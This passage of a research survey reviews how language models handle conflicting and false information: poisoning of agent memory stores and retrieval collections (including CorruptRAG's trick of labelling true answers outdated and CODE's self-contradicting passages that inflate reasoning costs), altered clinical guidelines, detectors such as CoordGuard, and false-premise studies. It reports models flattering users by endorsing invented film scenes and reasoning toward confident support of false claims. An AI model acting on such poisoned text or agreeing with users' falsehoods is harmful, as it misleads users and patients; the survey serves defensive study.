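|---|---|---|---|
| Forceful instruction to deny the subject | Instructions | −27.1% | −71.5% |
| Milder instruction to deny it | Instructions | −22.7% | −64.7% |
| Statement that no information exists | Instructions | −13.9% | −72.9% |
| Instruction to ignore the subject | Instructions | −10.0% | −68.0% |
| Contradiction | Changed facts | −10.1% | −50.1% |
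| Negation | Changed facts | −5.6% | −49.1% |
| Misspelled copy | Meaningless text | −9.1% | −44.3% |
| Shuffled copy | Meaningless text | −6.3% | −38.4% |

The A-mem column is approximate. Recalculating it from the scores for each type of question makes most of the losses about two points smaller.

Contradictions did less damage than instructions and only slightly more than meaningless text. A misspelled copy of a true memory usually makes no new claim, yet it lowered Mem0's score by 44%, compared with 50% for a contradiction. Much of the damage to Mem0 therefore probably came from something other than the model believing a false claim. The added texts may have displaced true memories from the ten retrieved. Mem0 also uses a language model to compare each new memory with similar old ones and decide whether to update or delete them, so adding a false memory may have erased a true one before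 anyone asked a question. Piehl and colleagues suggest this as one reason Mem0 did worse than A-mem. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because they didn't test the effect of adding harmless memories.

Tests with larger models also suggest that the memory system mattered more than the model. With Mem0, contradictions lowered F1 by 50% to 51% for Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) and GPT-oss (20 billion). With A-mem, the loss was 10.1% for Llama 3.2 but only 2.0% and 2.4% for the two larger models. These models apparently handled a contradiction fairly well when the true memory remained in the store beside it.

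Piehl and colleagues classify one attack, the statement that no information exists, as an instruction, although it is worded as a false claim about the memory store. It was the most damaging single attack on Mem0. Falsely claiming that information is missing can thus do more harm than stating a false fact, perhaps because many models learn to admit when they lack information.

Piehl and colleagues also used many false memories. They generated a false counterpart for each true memory, so about half of the memories were false. In the attacks they checked, a search for ten memories returned at least one false one for 98% to 99.8% of questions. The systems were weak even without an attack. With Llama 3.2, fewer than 13% of answers exactly matched the reference for any type of question.

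Retrieving more memories didn't help Mem0 when the store contained contradictions. Raising *k*, the number of memories retrieved, from 10 to 30 lowered its overall F1 from 11.3 to 10.4 out of 100. Without an attack, the same change improved F1 from 23.6 to 25.6.

In the second setting, the attacker hasn't seen the conversation but knows a question that the user will ask. The attacker adds one memory that repeats the question and gives a wrong answer. This lowered F1 by 40% to 48% with A-mem and 44% to 52% with Mem0, depending on the model. With A-mem, contradictions written without knowledge of the question lowered F1 far less. A memory that repeats the question ranks high for that question and includes an answer, whereas a contradicted memory may have little to do with what the user asks.

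Piehl and colleagues suggest keeping conflicting memories and marking them as disputed, instead of letting the system delete one. They didn't test this.

### A document that presents the right answer as outdated

Knowing the question also helps an attacker who can add a document to a collection. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Baolei Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CorruptRAG, an attack that needs only one false text per question. The attacker knows the question and its correct answer but can't see the collection, the retriever or the model. Adding the text is realistic if the system draws on sources that the public can edit, such as Wikipedia.

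The false text has two parts. The first repeats the question, so that its embedding is close to that of the user's query. The second mentions the correct answer but describes it as an outdated error, and presents the attacker's answer as the current one. In a second version of the attack, a language model rewrites the text as a coherent passage, so that it can also affect answers to related questions.

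Baolei Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on 100 questions from each of three datasets. The system retrieved five texts per question, and these included the false text about 98% to 100% of the time. They also ran earlier attacks with a single false text each. An attack succeeded if the model gave the attacker's chosen answer.

| False text | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Text optimised only for similarity to the question | 1% to 10% |
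| Passage supporting a wrong answer | 52% to 83% |
| Explicit instruction to give a wrong answer | 64% to 95% |
| CorruptRAG, first version | 84% to 98% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten as a passage | 85% to 97% |

The ranges cover the three datasets and four models: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may resist the attack better. The main results don't include answer accuracy, but if a response that gives the attacker's answer counts as wrong, accuracy on these questions was at most 2% to 16%.

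The first row shows that getting a text retrieved does little by itself to mislead the model. The optimised text reached the model almost every time, but it contained nothing to support the wrong answer. A passage that supported a wrong answer was far more effective, and CorruptRAG did better still by also including a reason to dismiss the true texts beside it. Retrieving 30 texts instead of 5 hardly changed its success rate, so additional true texts did not outweigh the false one. The attack also still worked when Baolei Zhang and colleagues deleted words such as "outdated" or "latest" one at a time, so it doesn't depend on a single trigger word.

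Such texts are hard to filter because legitimate corrections have the same form. A hospital that changes a recommended dose may publish a notice that lists the old dose as out of date and gives the new one. A model should usually follow such a notice, but it can't tell an honest one from a forged one by the wording. When Baolei Zhang and colleagues used a language model as a detector, it flagged 10% of the CorruptRAG texts and 20% of the clean ones. The same detector caught 95% of the explicit instructions. Adding extra correct texts reduced the success rate of the simpler wrong-answer passages from 69% to 14%, but reduced CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80%.

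An attacker who doesn't know the question has a harder task. In *The RAG Paradox*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) copied documents from a collection, reversed the relations between the people and things in them, and swapped some of the names. They had a language model write new documents that kept much of the original vocabulary, then added these false documents to the collection. Accuracy on one dataset fell by about 21% with the dense retriever Contriever, but by only 2% to 5% with most other retrievers. Reversing the relations did more damage than any other step.

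### Altered clinical guidelines

In these retrieval attacks, the false text appears alongside several others, and a model may favor it because of its rank, its wording or the number of true texts beside it. Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, left out the retrieval step and tested only how models choose between two texts. They wrote 500 short hospital cases, each with a clinical question, and paired an authentic guideline excerpt with a copy containing one alteration. Each of 21 language models saw the case and both excerpts, in random order, and had to pick the more trustworthy excerpt.

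The models picked the altered excerpt in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions, where guessing would give 50%. The error rate depended strongly on the alteration:

| Alteration | Altered excerpt chosen |
|---|---|
| Drug safety warning removed | 61.7% |
| Allergy information deleted | 54.9% |
| Contraindication removed | 54.9% |
| Dose changed | 54.2% |
| Wrong patient population | 49.9% |
| False mark of authority added | 47.4% |
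| Recommendation reversed | 44.2% |
| Instruction to prefer this excerpt inserted | 43.8% |
| Invented citation added | 39.3% |
| Version marked as archived | 11.9% |

The counts behind these rates add up to 12,002 decisions, more than the study made, so the individual percentages are approximate. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is too large for this discrepancy to explain.

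The models did worst on the alterations most likely to hurt a patient. A missing warning leaves no suspicious sentence, so a reader has to compare the excerpts line by line to notice the omission. In 67% of the wrong choices, the model's explanation described the two excerpts as equivalent. The models also missed reversed recommendations 44% of the time, although they read both versions in full, whereas the drift guard relied on embeddings.

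An archive label was by far the easiest alteration to detect. Models have apparently learned to reject sources marked as out of date, which is sensible when the label is genuine. This may help explain why CorruptRAG, which marks true information as out of date, works so well.

The order of the excerpts affected the models' choices more than their content did. The models chose the first excerpt 72.7% of the time. They chose the authentic excerpt in 82.3% of decisions when it came first, but in only 36.7% when it came second. A model that ignored the content and picked the first excerpt 72.7% of the time would score 72.7% and 27.3%, so reading the excerpts added only about 9.5 percentage points in each case. Retrieval systems often list texts in order of similarity, so a false guideline that is slightly more similar to the question than the authentic one may also gain the advantage of coming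 first.

The best model, DeepSeek Reasoner, chose correctly 78.2% of the time, but it fell below 50% on missing warnings and changed doses. The worst, Mixtral-8x7B, scored 44.0%. The three models that reason at length before answering averaged 71.2%, compared with 57.4% for the other 18. It is hard to generalise from this difference with so few models.

The study is a preprint, and its task is simpler than clinical work. The models couldn't look up the guideline elsewhere, and the prompt required them to choose one excerpt. In a real system, the model might combine the two texts or report the discrepancy. It might also receive only the altered text and have nothing to compare it with.

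### How models resolve conflicting evidence

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, built a dataset of 5,781 questions with conflicting evidence. About half have a single correct answer, and these involve three types of conflict. In temporal conflicts, the statements were true at different times. In misinformation conflicts, a plausible false claim contradicts sound evidence. Inferential conflicts can be resolved only through several steps of reasoning.

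Of the seven models, GPT-5 did best on the temporal questions, answering 68.0% correctly, and on the misinformation questions, with 61.5%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best on the inferential questions, with 44.3% to GPT-5's 43.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.7% on temporal conflicts but only 38.6% on misinformation. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored between 19.5% and 27.5% on all three types. The main results don't include the same questions without the conflict, so some of the errors may come from the difficulty of the questions rather than from the conflict. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier.

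Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal state reflects a conflict. They gave Llama-3.1-8B pairs of matched inputs, one with conflicting evidence and one with consistent evidence, and trained a linear classifier on the model's internal state at each layer. For most types of conflict, the classifier told the two apart with an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle and later layers. Temporal conflicts were detectable in earlier layers than misinformation and inferential conflicts. The classifier may have relied partly on differences in wording between the two versions, but the result suggests that the model often has some internal signal of a conflict and still gives the wrong answer.

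The same preference for the first text appeared in tasks where the model had to summarise several conflicting pieces of evidence. To measure how much each piece contributed, Yang and colleagues used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Let *v*(*S*) be the average log-probability per token that a separate small model gives to the summary when it sees only the evidence in the set *S*. With two pieces of evidence, the contribution of the first is

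φ₁ = ½ [*v*({1}) − *v*(∅)] + ½ [*v*({1, 2}) − *v*({2})]

The formula measures how much the first piece raises the probability of the summary, averaged over two cases, one where it is added alone and one where it is added after the second piece. For summaries by Llama-3.1-8B, the first piece of evidence received 69.0% of the credit when the texts described different people or things with the same name, compared with about 34% under an equal division. When the texts expressed different viewpoints, it received 35.0%, compared with an equal share of about 22%. Randomizing the order of the evidence didn't remove the effect, because whichever piece came first then had the advantage.

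Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by changing the model's internal state while it wrote. They recorded the state after the model had read all the evidence together, and the states after it had read each piece alone. If the model gave every piece equal weight, the combined state should lie near the average of the separate ones. It lay closer to the state for the first piece. They averaged the difference over a sample of inputs, scaled it to a vector *u* of length 1 that points from the combined state towards the average, and added *u* to the model's state *h* at each step:

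*h* ← *h* + *u*

This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 19.5% to 38.7% on temporal conflicts and from 27.5% to 35.4% on misinformation. GPT-oss-20B improved less, from 63.2% to 64.1% on temporal conflicts and from 51.8% to 56.0% on misinformation. The position bias explains part of Llama's errors, but most of its answers were still wrong after the change. The method also requires access to the model's internal states, which customers don't have when a company offers a model only through an online service.

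### Contradictions that make a model reason longer

A model that notices a conflict and tries hard to resolve it can still cause a problem, because reasoning takes time and money. *CODE* (Xiaolei Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack meant to lengthen a model's reasoning without making its answer wrong. The attacker can query the system and add documents to its collection but cannot access the model's internals.

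For each question, the attacker adds one passage that contradicts itself. The questions ask for a number, and the passage offers three slightly different numbers, each explained by a different way of counting. It also contains a rule about how many of these three statements are true, but its evidence supports a different number of them. The rule and the evidence cannot both be right, so the model keeps rechecking. A program then rewrites the passage's style several times and keeps the versions that make the model use the most reasoning tokens. Because the conflict is within a single passage, comparing that passage with other documents would not be enough to find it.

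Xiaolei Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 200 questions from each of two datasets. The retriever returned the passage for every question. The table gives the averages for the HotpotQA dataset.

| Model | Reasoning tokens, clean | Reasoning tokens, with the passage | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, with the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 383 | 7,996 | 50% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,549 | 10,721 | 57% | 72% |
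| Qwen-Plus | 2,252 | 55,665 | 54% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 941 | 9,795 | 50% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 | 447 | 3,376 | 72% | 81% |

Across the two datasets, reasoning became 5.3 to 24.7 times as long. Accuracy rose for every model on both datasets, most likely because one of the three numbers in the passage is the correct answer, so the increase doesn't show that contradictions help models reason. The attack is hard to notice because users get answers at least as good as before, even though the operator pays for up to nearly 25 times as many reasoning tokens.

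The contradiction accounted for most of the extra reasoning, and the stylistic rewriting added a smaller amount for most models. But Xiaolei Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the passage with a consistent one of equal length and detail, so some of the increase may come from the passage's complexity. Instructions to reason briefly considerably reduced the extra reasoning for some models. Qwen-Plus went from 24.7 times its normal number of reasoning tokens to 2.9 times. Across all the defences they tried, including one that filters out untrustworthy passages, models still used between 2.1 and 14.6 times as many reasoning tokens as normal.

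### Looking for groups of similar documents

One defence against false documents is to accept the answer that most of the retrieved documents support, on the assumption that most of them are trustworthy. An attacker can defeat this by adding several documents that support the same wrong answer. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Zeyan Li, Guo and Xu, released in October 2026 ahead of a 2027 conference) proposes CoordGuard, a detector that looks for such groups in embedding space.

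The researchers added three false passages for each question, and the system retrieved five texts. It retrieved at least one false passage for 94.1% of the questions and all three for 52.9%, which gave the attacker a majority of the texts. Two defences based on agreement among sources held attack success to 22.8% when the system retrieved one false passage, but the success rate rose to about 52% with two and 59% with three.

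CoordGuard compares each pair of retrieved passages *pᵢ* and *pⱼ*. It multiplies their similarity to each other by the lower of their similarities to the query:

*W*ᵢⱼ = cos(*pᵢ*, *pⱼ*) × min{cos(*q*, *pᵢ*), cos(*q*, *pⱼ*)}

It then measures how unusual each value is among all the pairs for that query:

*Z*ᵢⱼ = (*W*ᵢⱼ − median of *W*) / (median absolute deviation of *W*)

The median absolute deviation is the typical distance of the values from their median. If *Z* exceeds 1, CoordGuard links the two passages. Linked passages form groups, and a group scores higher when it has more passages and when they are more similar to each other and to the query. In its strictest mode, CoordGuard deletes the highest-scoring group before the passages reach the model.

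With one encoder, this mode reduced attack success from 57.6% to 16.7% among questions for which the system had retrieved a false passage, but it also lowered accuracy on clean questions from 32.8% to 19.2%. The loss of accuracy follows from how the method finds groups. By definition, about half of the pairs lie at least one median absolute deviation above or below the median, so some pair nearly always passes the test. CoordGuard deleted passages for about 90% of clean questions, often the ones that contained the answer. A milder mode that acts only on unusually high scores kept clean accuracy at 31.5% but let 33.1% of attacks succeed.

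Removing the false passages often failed to restore the right answer. Of the questions on which the attack had worked, 21% got the correct answer after the strict mode deleted a group, 12% still got the attacker's answer, and 61% got another wrong answer.

To test whether CoordGuard depends on coordination, Zeyan Li and colleagues kept the question and the true evidence fixed and varied only the number of false passages.

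| False passages retrieved | Attack success without CoordGuard | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 21.3% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 8.1% |

CoordGuard can't reliably catch a single false document, because a group must contain at least two passages. A lone false passage that resembles nothing else in the results stays in the model's input. CorruptRAG needs only one text, so this kind of detector is poorly suited to detecting it.

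Attack success with one false passage still fell by more than half, probably because the false passage sometimes formed a group with true passages on the same subject and CoordGuard deleted them together. The same would tend to happen to a hidden contradiction. Suppose a true guideline and its altered copy have a cosine of 0.96 with each other and 0.90 with the query, so that *W* is 0.96 × 0.90 = 0.864. If the median for all pairs is 0.53 and the median absolute deviation is 0.02, *Z* is about 17, far above the threshold of 1. CoordGuard would link the two guidelines and probably delete both, since it can't tell from their embeddings which one is true. An NLI model might detect that they disagree, but it would need other evidence to decide which to keep.

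## Questions that assume something false

False memories and documents reach a model through retrieval, but a user can also introduce a false claim by asking a question that assumes it. Usually nothing else in the prompt contradicts the claim, so the model has to use what it already knows to notice the error.

### What a question takes for granted

In linguistics, a presupposition of a statement is a claim that must be true for either the statement or its denial to be true. For example, "Anna has stopped smoking" and "Anna has not stopped smoking" both presuppose that she used to smoke. A question presupposes whatever all its direct answers require. "Why did Albert Einstein receive the 1920 Nobel Prize in Physics?" presupposes that he received that prize, because any reason given in reply would imply that he did. This presupposition is false, since he received the 1921 prize.

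Changing 1920 to 1921 makes the premise true. The two questions share 10 of their 12 distinct words, a token-Jaccard overlap of 0.83. Suppose an assistant for physics students has a topic filter that admits a question if its embedding lies close to an example on an approved subject. Both questions are about Einstein's Nobel Prize, so both should pass. To reject only the 1920 question, the filter would need the year of the prize, which a list of approved subjects doesn't contain. An encoder may have learned some association between Einstein and 1921, but small changes to numbers were among the edits that the drift guard in Frias's audit ranked worst.

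We can infer from how similarity filters work, and from the encoder tests, that these filters would pass such questions. The studies below put questions to language models without a similarity filter, so they measure only how the models respond to false premises.

Questions that assume something false are common. Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, cite earlier research that found false premises in about 25% of questions on the discussion site Reddit.

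### Knowing a fact and failing to use it

A model might accept a false premise because it doesn't know the relevant fact. To rule this out, Yuan and colleagues took facts about films and prizes from a public database, asked two versions of Llama 2 (a model family Meta released in 2023) about each one directly, and kept only the facts that the model got right. They then changed one detail in each fact to make it false, such as the year, and built four differently worded questions that presupposed the false version.

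On the film questions, the version with 13 billion parameters scored 100% when asked directly and 24.3% when the question contained the false premise. Yuan and colleagues had discarded every fact that the model got wrong when asked directly, so the 100% was guaranteed, and missing knowledge can't explain the drop to 24.3%.

Scores varied widely with the wording of the question, at 52.1%, 42.1%, 2.3% and 0.8% across the four templates. Part of this spread may come from the scoring rule, which counted an answer as correct only if it contained the true item. A model that said Einstein won the prize for his work on the photoelectric effect, without mentioning a year, would have failed despite saying nothing false. The rule is strict but not unreasonable, because such an answer would also have left the user's mistake uncorrected.

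To find out where the process goes wrong, Yuan and colleagues examined the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word of the input to another. They gave the model the false-premise question followed by a fill-in-the-blank sentence about the true fact, and ran it three times:

1. In the first run, they recorded the output of every head and the model's score for the true item, P.
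2. In the second, they replaced the false item with a meaningless placeholder and recorded the heads again.
3. In the third, they restored the original question but gave one head its output from the second run, while holding all the other heads at their output from the first. This produced a new score, P′.

The influence of that head is

*E* = P′ − P

A large positive value means that the true item becomes more likely when this head can't respond to the false one. A few heads, mostly in the first half of the model's layers, had far more influence than the rest. The two that Yuan and colleagues illustrate attend mostly to nearby words and give little weight to the link between the false item and the subject of the question. They conclude that these heads interfere with the recall of a stored fact. They measured one head at a time in two small models, so larger models may fail differently.

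### Falsehoods that the model wrote itself

*What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tests models on falsehoods that the models invented. Its method is called HAUNT, short for "hallucination audit under nudge trial", where a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The paper appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of ACL, a major conference on language processing.

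HAUNT has three steps. The model first writes two true and two false statements about a film. It then receives the four statements without their labels and marks each as true, false or unknown. Finally, in a conversation about the film, the user presents the two false statements as favourite scenes, which presupposes that the film contains them. Dutta and colleagues applied these steps to 1,000 films and 1,000 novels.

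| Model | Correct when checking its own statements about films | Agreed with its own falsehoods in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.9% | 13.3% |
| Grok 4 | 97.1% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 93.4% | Very few, the lowest of the five |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 91.7% | 64.6% |

The middle column leaves out cases where the model said it didn't know. Gemini and Claude checked their own statements about equally well, yet Gemini accepted more than half of its falsehoods and Claude hardly any. The difference must come largely from how the models respond to a user who seems sure. Gemini and DeepSeek often praised the user's choice and explained why the invented scene was so moving. The results for novels followed the same pattern.

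No one checked the full set of statements against the films, so a model may sometimes have labelled a true statement false and then correctly agreed with it. But most of the statements that the models accepted in conversation had also failed the models' own check, and labelling mistakes are unlikely to explain gaps of 50 percentage points.

In a simpler trial, Dutta and colleagues discussed each film with a model and then asked, "What about the scene with the Hitler reference?" The definite article presupposes that such a scene exists. They estimate that 11.6% of the films do mention Hitler. Twelve model versions confirmed the scene in 40.9% of films on average. When a model didn't confirm it, the user insisted once, which raised the average to 53.3%. GPT-5's rate rose from 46.1% to 67.9%, much higher than its 13.3% on its own falsehoods, possibly because those falsehoods describe specific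 events that conflict with the plot, whereas a passing mention of Hitler could occur in almost any film.

Claude Opus 4 confirmed a scene in only 9.2% of films even after the user insisted, which is below the estimated true rate. If that estimate is right, the model failed to confirm the reference in at least a fifth of the films that contain one. A model that avoids accepting false premises by agreeing with very little also rejects or ignores some true ones.

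### Invented terms in clinical cases

A question can also falsely assume that something exists. In a study published in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai wrote fictional patient cases, each with one made-up disease, symptom or test, and gave them to several language models. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the models routinely explained the invented term in confident detail. Medical Economics (2025), a trade publication, reports rates of up to 83% for this behavior when the prompt contained no safeguard.

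These models had a harder task than Llama 2 did. No stored fact contradicts an invented disease, so a model has to detect that the name is unfamiliar and give that more weight than a case description that presents the disease as real. These models also had no second text for comparison, unlike the models that Omar and colleagues tested on altered clinical guidelines.

Invented terms make scoring easier, because any substantial explanation of something that doesn't exist must be wrong. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) tested five models on 100 orthodontics questions, 45 of which name something that doesn't exist. They object to counting all such errors equally, because a made-up treatment protocol could affect what a clinician does very differently from a made-up citation. A rate such as 83% therefore doesn't show how many of the answers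 could have harmed a patient.

### Do reasoning models notice more?

The Llama 2 models answered at once, but newer models often write out their reasoning first, which gives them a chance to check a premise. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) measured how much this helps in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*. They collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge that earlier researchers had labelled as true, false or mixed. They turned each claim into five queries that differ in how strongly the user seems to believe it, and gave the queries to six models with reasoning turned on and off.

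A response counted as accurate if it agreed with a true claim, disagreed with a false one, or took no side on a mixed one. A language model judged the responses, and its labels on 397 of them closely matched those of three people (F1 score of 0.93). The table illustrates the five levels with a false claim about the Great Sphinx and gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of the six models.

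| What the user does | False claims rejected, reasoning off | False claims rejected, reasoning on | True claims supported, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the Sphinx lies east of the Nile | 82.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Has heard that it does and asks for more | 77.7% | 79.2% | 84.0% |
| Calls it widely accepted and asks for evidence | 74.6% | 76.4% | 86.1% |
| Mentions credible sources and requests an article confirming it | 62.2% | 70.3% | 88.9% |
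| Demands a report confirming it | 45.3% | 58.8% | 91.4% |

As the user sounds more certain, the model supports more true claims and rejects fewer false ones. Its knowledge hasn't changed between the rows, so it is just agreeing more often. Reasoning slows the decline in the third column but doesn't prevent it. With reasoning on, the six models failed to reject between 37% and 70% of false claims at the strongest level of certainty.

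The last two levels change the task as well as the premise. When a user demands a report confirming a claim, a model that writes a one-sided report is partly following instructions. The drop from 84.0% to 76.4% over the first three levels is much smaller, but it is a cleaner measure of the effect of a presupposition. The user still states the belief openly in those levels, and a premise in a subordinate phrase, like the year of Einstein's prize, may be easier to miss.

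Averaged over all levels and claims, reasoning raised accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. The gain came about in different ways:

| Model | False claims rejected, reasoning off | Reasoning on | True claims supported, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1% | 58.1% | 64.2% | 75.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7% | 67.2% | 76.8% | 69.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7% | 66.3% | 80.0% | 77.3% |
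| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% | 68.3% | 74.3% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 73.7% | 87.2% | 86.2% |

For GPT-5 Mini, "off" means its minimal setting. GPT-OSS improved on both true and false claims. Qwen 3 8B's rejection rate for false claims rose by 12.5 points, but its support rate for true claims fell by 7 points, so part of its improvement came from accepting fewer claims overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved almost entirely on true claims. A single accuracy figure doesn't show these differences, which matter when a model needs to challenge false premises without disputing correct ones.

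Sathyanathan and colleagues read the reasoning behind 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning. In 82% of those cases, it then made small factual errors while gathering support for the claim, and built on them until it reached a confident conclusion. In 43% of the 240, the model cited supporting facts selectively, omitted contrary ones or misrepresented the evidence. About 12% of the 240 contained invented evidence, nearly always when the user had asked for a piece of writing. These percentages describe only responses that supported a false claim, and they come from two of the weaker models.

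Reasoning also made the models give one-sided verdicts more often. GPT-OSS's accuracy on partly true claims fell from 25.7% with reasoning off to 7.9% with medium reasoning.

A semantic cache could spread the answer to a leading question much as it spreads a poisoned answer, but without an attacker. If one user asks a leading question, the cache might return the resulting answer to a later user who asks neutrally about the same claim. These studies did not test this.

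### Flawed requests for recommendations

*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests more recent models on 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations of films, news, local businesses, products and books. The model receives a user's history, information about the available items and a request with one planted fault, but no instruction to look for faults. In one example, the user wants a book printed in type larger than 12 points, but the data don't include type size.

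Chen and colleagues measured the share of requests in which the model noticed a fault (*D*), how accurately it then identified the cause (*L*, from 0 to 1) and how well it handled the problem (*S*, also from 0 to 1), for instance by asking a question or offering a conditional answer. They combined the three as

score = *D* × 2*LS* / (*L* + *S*)

For GPT-5.5, *D* is 0.596, *L* is 0.917 and *S* is 0.826, which gives a score of 0.518. The fraction alone is 0.87, so the model usually handled the faults it noticed well, and most of the score it lost came from the 40% it missed.

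| Model | Faults noticed | Combined score | Responses with serious invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.0% | 0.505 | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 59.8% | 0.525 | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.6% | 0.518 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.3% | 0.517 | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 59.1% | 0.526 | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.0% | 0.509 | 13.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.7% | 0.136 | 46.2% |

Many of the faults are not false premises, so these figures don't mean that GPT-5.5 accepts 40% of false premises. On average, the 11 models detected only 10.0% of the requests that lacked necessary information, but many people would not call it an error to recommend a film to someone who forgot to mention a preferred genre. The models detected 62.9% of the requests that contradicted the data or themselves, 67.2% of those that asked for something the system can't or shouldn't do, and 76.8% of those that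 relied on information absent from the data. Requests that contradict the data come closest to a false premise, but the 62.9% figure also covers requests that contradict themselves.

Three of the tested models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also judged the responses, and two of them had written the requests. Two people who scored 500 responses agreed with the judges 82.6% of the time.

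Chen and colleagues also gave the models 400 sound requests, each paired with a flawed version. The models objected to 0.55% of the sound requests and 49.45% of the flawed ones. How useful their objections would be in practice depends on how common flawed requests are. At these rates, if 250 of 1,000 requests were flawed, the models would make about 124 justified objections and 4 unjustified ones. If only 10 were flawed, they would make about 5 of each. The sound requests may have been unusually easy to accept, because a language model wrote them to be answerable from the data.

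Longer reasoning did not steadily improve the results. Chen and colleagues sorted the responses of seven models by reasoning length and divided each model's responses into ten equal groups. The combined score peaked at 0.562 in the third-shortest group and fell to 0.299 in the longest. The pattern remained when they controlled for the model, the type of fault and input length, but unusually hard requests might still cause both long reasoning and poor answers.

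### Asking the model to check, and giving it evidence

The easiest defence to add is a sentence in the prompt. The Mount Sinai researchers repeated their test with a one-line warning that the information in the case might be inaccurate, and this cut the errors nearly in half. The size of the effect suggests that the models could often detect an invented term but didn't check for one without a warning. Many errors remained, and the warning might also make a model treat real but rare diseases as suspect.

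Xu and Ma (2024), in *DecoPrompt*, cite a 2023 study in which explicitly telling models to check for false premises made them worse at answering questions with valid ones. They also cite evidence that asking a model to reason step by step increased errors on questions with false premises. This second finding seems to conflict with the gains that Sathyanathan and colleagues measured, but the earlier research used older models that were only prompted to reason, while the newer models were also trained to.

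Another option is to retrieve evidence about the premise before the model answers. A search for the reason behind Einstein's prize may return passages about the photoelectric effect that never mention the year, while a search for the year of the prize would expose the error. The system must therefore work out what the question presupposes before it searches. Even then, a document that repeats the false premise will probably rank high too.

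RPCBench offers some evidence of how much this could help, because its models missed about half of the faults even with the relevant data in the prompt. When Chen and colleagues deleted the information that had no bearing on the fault from 400 requests, the combined score rose by 0.138 and serious invention fell by 1.5 percentage points. A few passages about the premise may therefore work better than many about the general subject. But someone who knew the fault chose what to delete, and a retrieval system would not have that information.

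Retrieval takes time, so an operator may want to use it only on subjects where models are unreliable. Dutta and colleagues suggest finding these subjects by looking for disagreement between different models. In their tests, the models' verdicts agreed less about Bollywood films than about Hollywood films (0.59 against 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), which suggests that the models' knowledge of Bollywood is less reliable.

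### Rewording the question or changing the model's internals

Xu and Ma's defence, DecoPrompt, relies on the fact that a model may accept a false premise in one wording and reject it in another. When they asked a Llama 2 model who had invented the "ZeroGravity Boot", it replied that no such thing exists. When the user named a fictitious inventor and asked for more information, the model made up a biography. After a slight rewording of that second prompt, it again pointed out the error.

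DecoPrompt generates several paraphrases of the user's prompt and measures how predictable each one is to the model. For a prompt of *m* tokens, *x*₁ to *x*ₘ, the measure is

*H* = −(1/*m*) Σᵢ log p(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

The value is low when the model assigns each token a high probability given the ones before it. DecoPrompt passes on the paraphrase with the lowest value, because Xu and Ma found fewer hallucinations after more predictable prompts. In the ZeroGravity example, the value fell only from 0.682 to 0.673. Xu and Ma report that the method reduced hallucinations on two sets of false-premise prompts, one about fictitious people and one that credits celebrities with books they didn't write. Prompts chosen with one model also reduced hallucinations in others, so an operator can use the method with a model whose probabilities are hidden. DecoPrompt never checks whether the premise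 is true, so the paraphrase it chooses can still contain the false claim.

Yuan and colleagues' method, FAITH, finds the attention heads that most disrupt recall and sets their output to zero at the words that state the false item. It changed 5 heads in the smaller Llama 2 model and 15 or 20 in the larger one, roughly 1% or less of each model's heads.

| Model and questions | Without FAITH | With FAITH |
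|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, prizes | 14.4% | 38.6% |
| 7 billion parameters, films | 46.5% | 77.7% |
| 13 billion parameters, prizes | 4.8% | 24.3% |
| 13 billion parameters, films | 24.3% | 59.0% |

Switching off randomly chosen heads left the scores on film questions almost unchanged, at 46.2% and 23.9%, which is good evidence that the selected heads contribute to the error. Switching off the heads that Yuan and colleagues had identified from prize questions also improved scores on film questions, to about 77% in the smaller model and between 38% and 63% in the larger one.

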